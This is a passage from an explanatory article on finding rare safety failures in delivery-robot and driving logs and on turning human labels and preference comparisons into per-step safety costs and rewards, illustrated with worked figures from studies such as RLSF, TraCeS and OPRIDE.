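Each trigger misses some episodes. A contact sensor can fire on only 10 of the 200 close passes, and all 10 ended badly. Hard braking flags robots that detected the pedestrian late, but a robot that never detected her drives past at full speed and sets off no trigger unless she complains.

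Combining triggers catches some of the episodes that a single trigger would miss. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (2026) screened 5,781 occasions on which a driver took over from a car's automated system. A takeover qualified for review if it met any one of several indicators, and the percentile thresholds each selected roughly the most extreme 2%. People then labelled 749 takeovers by hand, or 13% of the total. In 323 of them, the car was closing rapidly on the vehicle ahead.

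A percentile threshold always flags 2% of episodes, however well or badly the cars drive, so engineers can't tell from the number of flags whether the driving has improved. A fixed threshold avoids this problem, but somebody has to choose the number.

The reviewers in that study also had a code for cases where the video showed a vehicle ahead that was missing from the car's log, appeared in it late or was represented wrongly. Any trigger that relies on the log's list of detected objects can miss such cases. If the delivery company flags every episode in which a robot comes within a metre of a detected pedestrian, it won't catch close passes where the robot failed to detect the pedestrian, which engineers would particularly want to see.

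Some selection happens before any trigger runs. In *DriveDNA* (2026), a dataset of everyday driving, nearly every drive has a compact log but only some have a full-rate one, and whether a drive has one correlates with the vehicle platform and device firmware. If the delivery company's braking trigger needed full-rate data, it would never send reviewers episodes from robots whose firmware didn't record it.

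### Scores from a trained model

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, scores driving with a model called the Critic. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a cycle in which the Critic flags poor driving in the logs, the company generates better alternatives as training data, and the Critic checks the result in simulation. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) adds that the Critic examines millions of road miles a week, so engineers can concentrate on the most complex cases. Feedback from riders and communities also helps identify cases worth examining.

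Both accounts are Waymo's own, and neither includes a miss rate for the Critic. A miss rate would be useful because Waymo builds the Critic and the driving software from the same underlying model. Waymo presents this as a strength, but the Critic may also miss a hazard that the driving software fails to recognise.

Researchers at Waymo used a different filter to build *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025), a public dataset of rare driving situations, such as debris on the road or unusual encounters with cyclists. Handwritten rules and a language model that can also interpret images reduced 6,391,012 miles of logs to 6,888, about 0.1%. People then reviewed those miles and kept 30%, or about 0.03% of the original total.

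Human reviewers found that most of the selected miles were false alarms, but their check can't measure how many rare situations the filter missed. Xu and colleagues say that such situations make up less than 0.03% of daily driving, but that figure counts only the ones the filter caught. If one in 2,000 of the remaining miles also qualified, the true share would be about two and a half times as high.

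A scoring model can also help collect its own training data. *Beyond the Beep* (2026) presents BADAS-2.0, which predicts collisions from dashcam video. Its developers ran the previous version over millions of unlabelled drives and sent every clip above a risk threshold to professional annotators, who confirmed or rejected it. They kept the confident false alarms as examples of scenes that look dangerous but aren't. This and a second collection method raised the number of labelled videos from 40,000 to 178,500. Positive examples rose only from 20,000 to 24,100, while negative ones rose from 20,000 to 119,500.

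This is somewhat circular, because the older model would tend to miss some of the clips that its successor most needed. It was unreliable on animals crossing the road, junctions at night and bad weather, because its training data contained too few examples of them. The developers' second method, which used a separate tool to collect rare events, was meant to fill these gaps.

### Searching for more of the same

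Once reviewers have found a failure, engineers can look for others like it. *SMc2f* describes the traditional approach as a structured query or a set of handmade rules. For the delivery fleet, engineers might search for every episode with a pedestrian less than a metre away, a robot moving faster than 1 metre a second and a pavement narrower than 2 metres. This search works if the log contains all three measurements.

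Programs can also group failures without being given any categories. *Unsupervised Discovery of Failure Taxonomies from Deployment Logs* (2025) applied such a program to 1,500 dashcam videos and obtained groups that included rear-end collisions, right-of-way violations at junctions and unsafe lane changes. If a similar program showed that 30 of the delivery fleet's close passes had happened at bus stops, engineers could pull every bus-stop episode from the log, including those that no trigger had flagged.

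However, all 1,500 videos showed a collision or near miss, so the program was sorting failures that somebody else had found. It would help less with kinds of failure that no trigger, model or reviewer had yet detected.

### What the triggers miss

Suppose the delivery company's triggers and scoring model together flag 80% of the 200 close passes and wrongly flag 5% of the other 9,800 episodes.

| | Close pass | No close pass | Total |
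|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 160 | 490 | 650 |
| Not flagged | 40 | 9,310 | 9,350 |

About 25% of the flagged episodes contain a close pass, compared with 2% of the whole log, so the 33 hours of review are much more productive. But the 40 missed passes are among the 9,350 episodes that nobody plans to watch, so reviewing the flagged ones more carefully won't reveal them.

The company can estimate what it has missed by drawing unflagged episodes at random. A sample of 300 contains 10 hours of video and would take about 15 hours to review in detail. The chance that it includes none of the 40 is roughly

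$$\left(1 - \frac{40}{9350}\right)^{300} \approx 0.28$$

So more than a quarter of such audits would come back empty, and a manager might conclude that the triggers catch everything. Statisticians have a shortcut for interpreting an empty sample, the rule of three. If $n$ random episodes contain no close pass, the 95% upper bound on the share that do is about $3/n$. The rule comes from asking how common close passes could be before an empty sample became a 1-in-20 surprise:

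$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If reviewers find no missed passes in 300 episodes, the bound is 1%, or about 94 of the 9,350. That is more than twice the actual number, and if there were that many, the triggers would catch only 63% of the total. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one of the 40 missed passes, reviewers would need to watch about 700 unflagged episodes. That would take 35 hours, slightly longer than reviewing everything the triggers flagged. Random audits are a slow way to find rare events, but they are the most direct way to measure how many the triggers miss.

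### An audit of undisputed labels

The same kind of audit can check labels. *Event2Reward* sent a record to a third reviewer when a person's annotation and a language model's differed on what had happened, or placed the event's start or end at least a tenth of the run apart. In the 1,370 disputes, the third reviewers backed the person 1,079 times and the model 230 times, revised both annotations in 47 cases and couldn't settle 14.

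Auditors who had not seen the earlier annotations found 26 faulty records in a sample of 800 undisputed ones, which implies about 220 among all 6,776. The third reviewers had found 277 mistaken human annotations among the disputed records. The error rate was about 3% for undisputed records and 20% for disputed ones, but there were so many more undisputed records that the two groups had similar numbers of errors. Correcting only the disputed records would have left a large share of the mistakes in the training data.

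### Correcting for how episodes were chosen

After the audit, the delivery company has 950 reviewed episodes. Suppose the 300 random ones included one close pass, bringing the total to 161. Dividing 161 by 950 gives a rate of 17%, more than eight times the true 2%, because the triggers selected for risky episodes.

The correction is to weight each reviewed episode by one over its chance of selection:

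$$\hat{N} = \sum_i \frac{y_i}{\pi_i}$$

Here $y_i$ is 1 if reviewed episode $i$ contains a close pass and 0 otherwise, $\pi_i$ is the probability that the episode would be selected for review, and $\hat{N}$ is the estimated number of close passes in the whole log. Every flagged episode was certain to be selected, so its weight is 1. An unflagged episode had a 300 in 9,350 chance of being selected, so its weight is about 31. The estimate is 160 + 31 = 191, close to the true 200.

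The estimate is right on average over many audits, but the estimate from a single audit can be well off. If the audit had found no close passes, the estimate would be 160, and if it had found three, about 254. The company shouldn't take a rise from 191 to 222 between two months as evidence that its robots have become more dangerous, since one extra clip of a close pass in the sample would produce it.

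The auditors in *Event2Reward* needed a similar correction because they had checked every record in certain rare categories but only a random sample of the others. The correction changed the error rate only slightly, from 3.25% to 3.24%.

Weighting can't correct for episodes that had no chance of selection. If some delivery robots' firmware kept their episodes out of the log, the estimate would omit their close passes. Weighting also requires a record of how each clip was chosen. If an engineer adds 20 clips because they looked interesting, their chance of selection is unknown, so the estimate has to exclude them.

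### Clips that teach the model most

Reviewers' time is also limited when the aim is to train a model, and a random clip often shows behaviour that the model already scores correctly. Active selection means asking for labels on the clips expected to teach the model most. One common method trains several reward models on the same labels and picks clips on which their scores differ. (Chirra and colleagues' rule of showing people unfamiliar situations has a similar purpose.)

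Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *OPRIDE*, argue that selecting by disagreement over rewards can waste questions on behaviour that no good policy would produce. Their method works with preference comparisons, in which a person judges which of two clips is better. It trains several reward models and, for each, a value function $V$ that estimates how much reward the agent can expect to collect in total. It then looks for the two clips, $\tau_1$ and $\tau_2$, that maximise

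$$\left|\left(V_i(\tau_1) - V_j(\tau_1)\right) - \left(V_i(\tau_2) - V_j(\tau_2)\right)\right|$$

where $i$ and $j$ are two of the value functions. Suppose the first gives the clips 8 and 3, and the second gives them 4 and 6. The expression equals 7, and since the two functions favour different clips, a person's answer will count against one of them. Now suppose the scores are 8 and 7 from the first and 5 and 4 from the second. The functions still disagree about each clip, but both put the first clip ahead by 1, so the expression is 0 and the answer would not help to choose between them.

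With 10 comparisons per task, policies trained this way averaged 65.3 on a normalised score across ten simulated robot-arm tasks. The best competing method averaged 57.0, and one that selects comparisons by disagreement between reward models averaged 30.4. Part of the advantage came from a separate component that gives less weight to future rewards where the value estimates are uncertain. In a further test on seven tasks, Yang and colleagues kept that component fixed and changed only how the program chose comparisons. The average scores were 58 for random selection, 57 for selection by disagreement and 83 for OPRIDE's selection method.

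Two tasks account for about two thirds of that last gain. The score for inserting a peg, for instance, rose from 14 with random questions to 79, while the score for pressing a button rose only from 77 to 78. OPRIDE also did clearly worse than a competing method on a basketball task in the wider set. Still, it's striking that choosing by disagreement, which sounds sensible, did no better than choosing at random.

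The most dangerous clip may not be the most informative one to label. If a delivery robot runs over somebody's foot, every reward model may already give the clip a terrible score, so a label would change the models little. Reviewers might provide more information by comparing passing a pedestrian at 80 centimetres with waiting ten seconds for her to move on, even though neither clip shows an accident. Yang and colleagues deliberately accept less accuracy about low-reward behaviour because they only want to identify the best policy. That makes sense for training, but the company still has to find the clip of the injury, so it also needs its triggers.

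Active selection can also miss a danger that all the models misjudge in the same way. If every training label came from dry pavements, the models might agree that a fast descent on ice is safe, and active selection would then pass over the clip, though a random sample could still include it.

The pairs the models disagree on may also be hard for people to judge. In *FARPLS*, Lyu, Bai and colleagues (2024) interviewed 12 people who had compared clips of a robot arm, and found that long sessions could tire them and make their labels worse. They then built a labelling system that uses difficulty, familiarity and disagreement to order the pairs, and highlights unusual features of each clip. In a test with 42 people who each judged 105 pairs, those using the system labelled more consistently than those using a plain interface, but took longer. The test compared whole interfaces, so the improvement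 may have come more from the highlighting than from the order of the pairs.

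## How does a label on a whole segment become a safety signal for each step?

Suppose a reviewer watches a ten-second clip from the delivery fleet and marks it as unsafe because of a close pass. The training program adjusts the policy action by action, so it needs a safety signal for each step in the clip. Otherwise, making the close pass less likely would also discourage the harmless driving around it. Working out which steps made the clip unsafe is a credit assignment problem.

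Once every step has a cost, engineers can use constrained reinforcement learning, which trains the policy to earn as much reward as possible while keeping its expected cost under a limit $c_{max}$. A standard method is to subtract $\lambda$ times the cost from the reward. The algorithm raises $\lambda$ while the expected cost is above the limit and lowers it while the expected cost is below, so the penalty, unlike a fixed one, keeps growing until the policy meets the limit. The limit applies to the average, though, so a policy can satisfy it and still occasionally produce an episode with a very high cost.

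### Why a safe label is worth more than an unsafe one

Chirra and colleagues ask people to label a segment "unsafe" if even one step in it was unsafe. They expect the labels to be less consistent if people have to count the unsafe steps or decide for themselves how many are too many.

In a five-step clip, a delivery robot drives along an empty pavement, crosses a driveway, passes a pedestrian too closely, brakes hard and turns in at a gate. A safe label would mean that all five steps were safe, but the reviewer's unsafe label means only that at least one was unsafe. It rules out only one of the 32 possible combinations of safe and unsafe steps, the one in which all five are safe.

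Labels on other clips can help show which steps explain an unsafe label. If a reviewer marks a clip of a robot driving along the pavement, crossing a driveway and turning in at a gate as safe, only the close pass and the braking could still explain the unsafe label. But if robots brake hard after nearly every close pass and seldom at other times, more clips of the same length won't separate the two, though a shorter clip that starts with the braking would.

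A model can do this kind of elimination with probabilities. If $p_t$ is its estimate that step $t$ was safe, then the probability that a reviewer will mark the whole segment as safe is

$$p(\text{segment safe}) = \prod_{t} p_t$$

With $p_t = 0.9$ at each of five steps, the product is 0.59. Training adjusts the estimates so that the product is high for segments marked safe and low for the others. Over 500 steps, however, the same 0.9 gives a product of about $10^{-23}$. When Chirra and colleagues tried to train on whole episodes this way, the corrections to the model either vanished or became enormous.

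### RLSF: give every step the segment's label

Their alternative, Reinforcement Learning from Safety Feedback (RLSF), is much cruder. After each round of feedback, the program copies each segment's label onto every step in it and trains an ordinary classifier to predict the copied labels. If the reviewer was right, every unsafe step is labeled correctly, but many safe steps are labeled unsafe because they share a segment with an unsafe one.

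The method relies on safe steps also turning up in safe segments. With enough data, the classifier's estimate for a given step approaches

$$p^{safe} = \frac{d_g}{d_g + d_b}$$

where $d_g$ is how often the step appears in segments marked safe and $d_b$ is how often it appears in segments marked unsafe. RLSF gives the step a cost of 1 if this is below one half, and otherwise 0. Suppose crossing a driveway appears in 900 safe clips and 20 unsafe ones. Its estimate is 0.98, so it costs nothing. If hard braking appears in 30 safe clips and 150 unsafe ones, its estimate is 0.17, and the robot pays for braking as though it were dangerous.

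With correct labels and enough feedback to cover every situation, the learned cost can be too high but never too low, so a policy that meets the limit on the learned cost also meets it on the true one. This can still hold if reviewers sometimes miss a close pass, because the formula classes the pass as safe only if reviewers give clips containing it a safe label at least half the time. A hazard that most reviewers overlook would have a learned cost of zero.

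Excess caution can also be hard to unlearn. If the learned cost of a situation is too high, the policy avoids it, and reviewers never see the clips that would show it is safe. They get a chance to correct a cost that is too low, because the policy enters the situation. Chirra and colleagues suggest this is one reason their policies became overly cautious when the program kept only about the last two rounds of feedback. They also tried raising the cost limit to compensate for the inflated cost. This improved performance on a task where the inflation was severe, but engineers can't know in advance how much to raise the limit, and raising it too far removes the guarantee.

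RLSF chooses episodes by novelty. It converts each situation into a short binary code, so that similar situations tend to share a code, and counts the codes that have already appeared in reviewed episodes. An episode goes to the reviewer if enough of its codes are new. The number of requests therefore falls as the policy stabilizes, without a preset schedule. In one comparison, this method used about 1,950 requests and led to better policies than random selection or selection by the model's uncertainty, each with a budget of 2,000.

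In 7 of 11 benchmark tasks, RLSF reached roughly 80% of the performance of the best run by a method that was given the true cost. On a simulated walking task with a speed limit, RLSF received about 4,170 labels, one for each 1,000-step episode. Its policy broke the speed limit on 0.05% of steps and earned a reward of 2,783, compared with 2,947 for the best run with the true cost. On a driving task with a boundary, it earned a reward of only 9.4, compared with 14.3, which fits the warning about excess caution.

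A script with access to the true cost provided all this feedback. Using a script matters most for the tasks with small obstacles, where a robot touches something so briefly that a label on a long segment reveals little. For those tasks, Chirra and colleagues used segments of a single step. In one of them, the script labeled every step of about 7,900 episodes of 1,000 steps each, or about 7.9 million steps. A person giving one label a second would need about 2,200 hours, or more than a year of full-time work.

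The learned cost function can at least be reused on a different robot. Chirra and colleagues trained one with a simulated robot, using only measurements of its surroundings, and then used it to train a four-legged robot without new feedback. On two tasks, the second robot had fewer violations than one trained with the true cost, but it also earned less reward. A delivery company might reuse its labels in the same way when it buys a new model of robot, if the new model is no more dangerous at the same distance.

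### TraCeS: find the step where the odds dropped

RLSF judges each step on its own and needs to know the limit, but *TraCeS* (Low, Gong and Kumar, 2026) does neither. The reviewer only accepts or rejects each episode, and may apply an unwritten tolerance. For instance, a reviewer might accept a car leaving its lane to avoid a pothole, but reject one that does so at speed on a clear road. The method assumes that a rejected episode stays rejected, whatever the agent does afterwards.

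A neural network reads the episode step by step, keeping a summary of what has happened so far. At each step it outputs a factor $q_t$ between 0 and 1, which is the change in the estimated probability that the episode is still acceptable. The cost of the step is the negative logarithm of that factor:

$$P(\text{acceptable}) = \prod_{t} q_t, \qquad \tilde{c}_t = -\log q_t$$

For the five-step clip, the factors might be 0.99, 0.98, 0.30, 0.97 and 0.99. Their product is 0.28, so the network predicts a rejection. The costs are 0.01, 0.02, 1.20, 0.03 and 0.01, and nearly all of the total comes from the close pass.

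Chirra and colleagues had trouble with this same kind of product. Low and colleagues control it by adding logarithms and limiting how far any one step can lower the total. They also use labels from intermediate points in the episode.

The logarithms also provide a limit for constrained reinforcement learning. If engineers want at least 90% of episodes to be acceptable, they keep the expected total cost below $-\log 0.9$, or about 0.105. This limit is conservative, because the average of the logarithms of a set of numbers is never higher than the logarithm of the numbers' average. The limit still depends on the network predicting the reviewer's verdicts accurately.

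In simulated tests, a program rejected an episode once it had more than 25 unsafe steps, but TraCeS was not told this limit. The cost TraCeS learned for each step tended to peak near the step where the count passed the limit. That explains the rejection well, but a safety engineer may want to identify every dangerous step. If a delivery company tolerated two close passes per episode, the cost might fall mostly on the third, although the first two were just as dangerous. The company could avoid this by asking reviewers to reject any episode with a close pass.

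TraCeS kept the average number of unsafe steps over repeated runs below the limit of 25 on all 12 tasks. RLSF, which was given the limit, was tested on eight of them and exceeded it on one. TraCeS earned more reward than RLSF on six of those eight tasks and used fewer labelled episodes on six. RLSF was clearly better on the walking task, with more reward and almost no unsafe steps, but it used 15,227 labelled episodes, compared with 5,735 for TraCeS.

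Those counts understate the labelling. In the main tests, each labelled episode had a verdict every 20 steps, or every 5 in the shorter tasks, so a 1,000-step episode had 50 labels. The counts also leave out the labels in the existing dataset used to train the model that both methods started with. When Low and colleagues gave TraCeS a single verdict at the end of each of 5,000 episodes, it stayed under the limit on two of four tasks. It went slightly over on the third and averaged 51 unsafe steps on the fourth, about twice the limit.

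Low and colleagues describe TraCeS as robust to moderate label noise, and on three of four tasks it stayed under the limit with 10% of the labels flipped at random. On the fourth, which used a hopping robot, flipping 5% of the labels raised the average number of unsafe steps from 18 to 34. Human mistakes may do more damage than random ones if reviewers keep missing the same kind of hazard.

### A small test with a human reviewer

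Low and colleagues also tested the methods with human labels. A simulated two-legged runner had to stay upright for 150 steps, and an annotator watched recordings and rejected those in which it fell. Each method had three independent training runs, with 100 labelled episodes per run. The annotator then judged 10 new episodes from every run without knowing which method had produced them.

| Method | Episodes without a fall | Share |
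|---|---|---|
| TraCeS | 20 of 30 | 66.7% |
| RLSF | 15 of 30 | 50.0% |
| Simple baseline | 10 of 30 | 33.3% |

TraCeS leads RLSF by five episodes. Even if all 30 episodes per method were independent, the 95% interval for the difference would run from about 8 percentage points in favour of RLSF to 41 in favour of TraCeS. Episodes from the same training run share a policy, so the real uncertainty is larger.

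The blind scoring is a good feature, and the test shows that 100 human verdicts can be enough to teach a policy something. But a fall is one of the easiest failures to recognise, and it is harder for a reviewer to decide whether a robot passed too close to somebody. Low and colleagues also switched off the task reward for this test, so the policy never had to choose between speed and safety, which is the problem constrained reinforcement learning is meant to solve.

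### How finely should an episode be cut?

Shorter segments make credit assignment easier but require more labels. Du, Winnicki and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Feedback*, worked out how much the extra labels help. They divide an episode of $H$ steps into $m$ equal segments and assume that the reviewer gives each a thumbs up with probability

$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-x}}$$

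where $x$ is the total reward in the segment. They measure learning by regret, which here means the reward that the agent gives up over all its training episodes compared with the best policy. The bound on regret contains the factor

$$\exp\left(\frac{H\, r_{max}}{2m}\right)$$

where $r_{max}$ is the largest possible reward, positive or negative, for a single step. They also prove that no algorithm can avoid an exponential factor of nearly this size.

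Verdicts on long segments become too predictable to distinguish similar policies. Suppose an episode has 100 steps, with up to 0.1 of reward per step. The best policy earns 10 and a slightly worse one earns 9. Both get a thumbs up more than 99.98% of the time, so thousands of labels might not separate them. If the reviewer instead labels five 20-step segments, the policies earn 2 and 1.8 per segment, and their approval rates are 88% and 86%. A few thousand labels would reveal that difference.

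*Reinforcement Learning with Segment Reward Feedback under Linear Function Approximation* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) extends the theory to agents that face too many situations to list, by describing each situation with a set of features. The same exponential factor appears, and the paper's lower bound on regret multiplies it by $\sqrt{m}$.

| Segments per episode | Exponential factor | Factor times $\sqrt{m}$ |
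|---|---|---|
| 1 | 148 | 148 |
| 2 | 12.2 | 17.2 |
| 5 | 2.7 | 6.1 |
| 10 | 1.6 | 5.2 |
| 100 | 1.05 | 10.5 |

Most of the benefit comes from the first few cuts. Beyond about ten segments, the last column rises again because the totals become so small that each verdict is nearly random. A single perfect step, worth 0.1, would get a thumbs up only 52.5% of the time. The bounds leave out constants, so ten is not a recommendation for any real system.

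When the reviewer reports a segment's total reward (a summed score), cutting the episode into shorter segments hardly helps. Engineers get more scores, but each covers less of the episode, and the two effects roughly cancel when they estimate the value of a whole episode. In small simulations with 100-step episodes, Du and colleagues found that shorter segments reduced regret steeply with yes-or-no labels but barely changed it with summed scores.

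A delivery company could approximate a summed score by asking reviewers to count the close passes in an episode. But the theory assumes that such numbers are right on average, and Chirra and colleagues prefer yes-or-no questions partly because people are less consistent when they give numbers.

The yes-or-no theory doesn't quite describe a safety reviewer either, because it adds up the good and bad steps, and enough careful driving can cancel out a close pass. Under the "any unsafe step" rule, one unsafe step makes the whole segment unsafe. But this rule can also make the labels on long segments too predictable. In the driving simulations of Chirra and colleagues, an untrained policy was so unsafe that every long segment would have been marked unsafe, and the labels would not have shown which steps were unsafe, so they used single-step segments there too.

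In the delivery fleet, by contrast, 98% of episodes contain no close pass. One label on each of those episodes marks every step as safe, so only the unsafe episodes need to be divided into clips. Reviewers would give 7,800 labels if they divided all 650 flagged episodes into ten-second clips, but 2,570 if they first labelled whole episodes and then divided only the 160 unsafe ones.

Liu and colleagues also asked whether it helps to cut an episode according to what happens in it. In their analysis, this makes almost no difference, and segments of equal length give the best bound. The analysis covers how much information the labels contain, but not how easily a person can judge a clip. A reviewer would probably rather see an entire encounter with a pedestrian than two clips that split it.

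### Learning from a log with one label per episode

Both RLSF and TraCeS collect new episodes as the policy changes, and so do the algorithms of Du and Liu and their colleagues. A company that wants to learn entirely from its existing log has a harder task, because it can't send the robot out to check a doubtful case. Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, prove that one label per episode can be enough for this, under several conditions:

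- The label has to equal the episode's total reward on average, so a noisy score is fine but a biased one isn't.
- The log has to cover the situations and actions that the best policy would reach.
- The engineers' family of reward models has to include the true per-step reward.
- Their models of future reward have to be flexible enough to represent the calculations that the algorithm performs with any of those candidate rewards.

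If these hold, the number of labelled episodes needed to come within $\varepsilon$ of the best policy's total reward grows roughly as

$$\frac{H^4\, C}{\varepsilon^2}$$

Here $C$ measures how thin the coverage is. If the best policy would wait at a particular kerb 20 times as often as the robots in the log did, $C$ is at least 20. Doubling the length of the episodes multiplies the data requirement by 16 for the same $\varepsilon$. Having a single label instead of a reward for every step increases the data requirement by a factor of $H$, and Ren and Xie prove that no algorithm can avoid this increase.

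The first condition rules out the verdicts that safety reviewers usually give, because a reviewer who accepts an episode only if every step was safe isn't reporting a total. Ren and Xie study a version of this where an episode is worth 1 if every step succeeds and 0 otherwise, and the goal is to maximise the share of successful episodes. They show that learning from a log may then require on the order of $2^H$ episodes, even with good coverage and a completely predictable environment.

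Such a number could arise from a log in which the agent chose at random between two actions at each of 100 steps, and only one action was right each time. Only about one episode in $2^{100}$ would succeed. The rest would all get the same label, so until a success turned up, the labels wouldn't show which actions were right. Ren and Xie also identify cases where the requirement is far smaller, depending on how much information the final label retains about individual steps. The delivery log should be much closer to those cases, because most of its episodes are safe, and a safe label means that every step in the episode was safe. A log from a robot that had barely learned to drive could be nearer the worst case.

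## What do comparisons between recorded clips teach?

A reviewer who can't decide whether a clip is unsafe may still be able to tell that it is worse than another. With enough of these preference comparisons, engineers can derive a reward for every step.

### Turning choices into a reward

The standard formula comes from a model that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. A reward model gives every step a number, and the program adds up the numbers in each clip. If the totals for clips A and B are $R_A$ and $R_B$, the predicted chance that a reviewer prefers A is

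$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{R_A}}{e^{R_A} + e^{R_B}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(R_A - R_B)}}$$

Equal totals give 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73%, and a lead of 3 gives 95%. Elo ratings in chess turn the gap between two players into a chance of winning in much the same way. Training adjusts the rewards to make the reviewers' actual choices as likely as possible, by lowering

$$\text{loss} = -\sum \log P(\text{chosen clip} \succ \text{rejected clip})$$

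Suppose a reviewer compares two three-step clips from the delivery fleet. In clip A the robot waits for a pedestrian, and in clip B it squeezes past the pedestrian. An early reward model that mostly rewards forward movement gives the steps in clip A 0.2, 0 and 0.3, and those in clip B 0.6, 0.3 and 0.6. The totals are 0.5 and 1.5, so the predicted chance that the reviewer prefers A is 27%. The reviewer chooses A, which makes the loss 1.31. Training then raises the rewards in A and lowers those in B. If the totals end up swapped, the predicted chance of choosing A rises to 73% and the loss falls to 0.31.

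This answer counts equally against all three steps of clip B, including the harmless approach before the close pass. Other comparisons have to show that the approach was fine, as safe segments do in RLSF.

Comparisons also don't determine the overall level of the reward. Adding 1 to the reward at every step of two three-step clips raises both totals by 3 and doesn't change any prediction. If both clips show a robot bumping into somebody, the reviewer picks the gentler bump, and her answer doesn't record that both were unacceptable. A team that wants a cost function with a limit will therefore probably need some absolute labels as well.

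### The 2017 experiments

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) scaled this method up to large neural networks. Agents practised simulated robot tasks and Atari games while people, mostly contractors, compared clips of one to two seconds. An average comparison took three to five seconds. With 700 comparisons, which take less than an hour at that pace, the policies nearly matched ones trained on the true reward in all eight robot tasks. The researchers themselves made 900 comparisons to teach a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips, a behaviour that is hard to describe in a formula.

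The Atari results were more mixed. With 5,500 human comparisons, the agent never learned to beat the first level of Q*bert, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. On the driving game Enduro, learning from human comparisons worked better than training on the true reward, because people gave the agent credit for any progress towards passing another car.

Christiano and colleagues used comparisons because people found it much easier to give consistent comparisons than consistent scores. They also tested both formats with a program in place of the reviewer, which removes human inconsistency. Comparisons still worked much better on the robot tasks, probably because total rewards vary so much in size that they are hard for a model to predict. On the Atari games, where the rewards had been reduced to little more than their sign, neither format was consistently better.

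People make mistakes in comparisons, so the training formula assumed that 10% of answers were random. For a pair whose totals differ by 10, this assumption reduces the loss added by one wrong click from about 10 to about 3.

When clips were very short, reviewers spent most of their time working out what was going on. Beyond a certain length, review time grew roughly in proportion to clip length. The model learned more per comparison from longer clips but less per frame, so Christiano and colleagues looked for the shortest clips for which review time was roughly proportional to length. That minimum length is probably greater for delivery robots, since a reviewer needs to see the pedestrian, the approach and the pass.

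In another test, Christiano and colleagues gathered all the labels at the start of training instead of throughout. The agent playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and it repeated the same rally indefinitely. A program had supplied the labels, so careless reviewing can't explain the failure. As the policy changed, it behaved in ways the early labels didn't cover, which is also why teams label in rounds. The researchers concluded that human feedback generally has to continue alongside training.

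A delivery company that reviews episodes in rounds already follows that advice. It would have problems if it labelled its log only once and then trained a policy without restriction on the resulting reward.

### Learning from the log alone

The policy can also learn from logged episodes alone, without the robot moving during training. *Offline Preference-Based Apprenticeship Learning* (Shin, Brown and Dragan, 2021) proposed an early system of this kind, OPAL. It shows a reviewer pairs of clips from an existing log, fits reward models to her choices and uses those models to score every step in the log. An offline reinforcement learning algorithm then trains the policy on the scored log.

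In a small simulated maze with a million logged steps, 15 comparisons were enough to train a policy almost as good as one trained with the true reward, but they were too few in a larger maze. A program with access to the true reward made these comparisons. In another test, one of the researchers made them, using a log of a simulated robot travelling between random points. The robot learned from the comparisons to circle anticlockwise, although no logged episode showed it doing so.

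Another test is closer to safety work: after 25 comparisons, the policy took a longer route to its goal to avoid a forbidden area in the middle of a maze. A delivery company might similarly use a log of ordinary trips to teach its robots to go around a playground, provided the log includes the surrounding streets.

*Hindsight Preference Learning for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Gao, Fang and colleagues, 2024) describes several later methods that change parts of this recipe. IPL (2023) does without a separate reward model, and CPL (2023) trains the policy directly on the comparisons. Preference Transformer (2023) lets some steps count more than others in a clip's total.

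Gao and colleagues' method deals with lucky endings. Their example is a choice between a gamble that turns out well 10% of the time and badly otherwise, and a safe option worth 0. In their four sample comparisons, three of the five clips that show the gamble end well. A standard reward model gives the gamble part of the credit for those good endings, and so scores it above the safe option. Their method instead makes the reward for an action depend on what follows it in the clip, then averages that reward over likely futures, estimated from the whole unlabelled log. Since the gamble usually ends badly in the log, its average reward falls.

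### Reward received or decisions made?

All of these methods depend on an assumption about why a reviewer prefers one clip to another. The usual assumption is that she prefers the clip with the higher partial return, which is the sum of the rewards within it. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) argue in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* that people respond more to regret, which measures how far the decisions in the clip fell short of the best available ones.

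They illustrate the difference with two clips of a fast car near a brick wall. In the first, the car starts out safe and speeds towards the wall, and the clip stops just before the crash. In the second, the car starts out in serious danger and escapes with a scrape. When chance plays no part, the regret of a clip is

$$\text{regret} = V^*(\text{start}) - \left(\text{partial return} + V^*(\text{end})\right)$$

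where $V^*$ is the most reward that the car could still collect from that point. Knox and colleagues don't put numbers on the crash and the scrape, so suppose that they cost 100 and 5.

- The first clip has a partial return of 0, because nothing has happened yet. Its start is worth 0 and its end is worth −100, so its regret is 0 − (0 − 100) = 100.
- The second clip has a partial return of −5. Its start is worth −5, because a scrape was the best possible result, and its end is worth 0. Its regret is −5 − (−5 + 0) = 0.

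With these numbers, the partial-return model predicts that a reviewer will choose the car heading for the crash more than 99% of the time. The regret model predicts the opposite choice with near certainty, and most people would presumably make that choice.

Knox and colleagues tested the two views by teaching people a game in which a delivery van crosses a grid. Reaching the destination earned $50, hitting a sheep cost $50, and most moves cost a dollar or two. The final dataset had 1,812 comparisons from 50 people. The regret model predicted people's choices with an average loss of 0.57, compared with 0.62 for partial return and 0.69 for guessing. These losses correspond to giving the actual choices probabilities of roughly 57%, 54% and 50%. Regret described the choices better than partial return did, but it left most of the variation unexplained.

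Both models always led to nearly optimal driving with about 180 comparisons or more, but with about 90 or fewer, the regret model did so more often than the partial-return model. Knox and colleagues had collected some of the comparisons specifically to help the partial-return model. Without those comparisons, the partial-return model led to worse driving than random moves.

One problem with partial return is that it leaves the level of reward undetermined. A van that loses a dollar per move does best by hurrying to its destination, but one that gains a dollar per move does better by driving around forever. Partial return predicts the same choices between clips of equal length in both cases, so the comparisons can't show which reward is right. Regret predicts different choices because the best decisions are different in each case.

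The data cover only people who had understood the game, because Knox and colleagues discarded the answers of those who did badly on a comprehension test or preferred hitting a sheep to missing it. That is reasonable in a game with known rules, but a safety team often won't know the right answers in advance.

### What the reviewer expects to happen next

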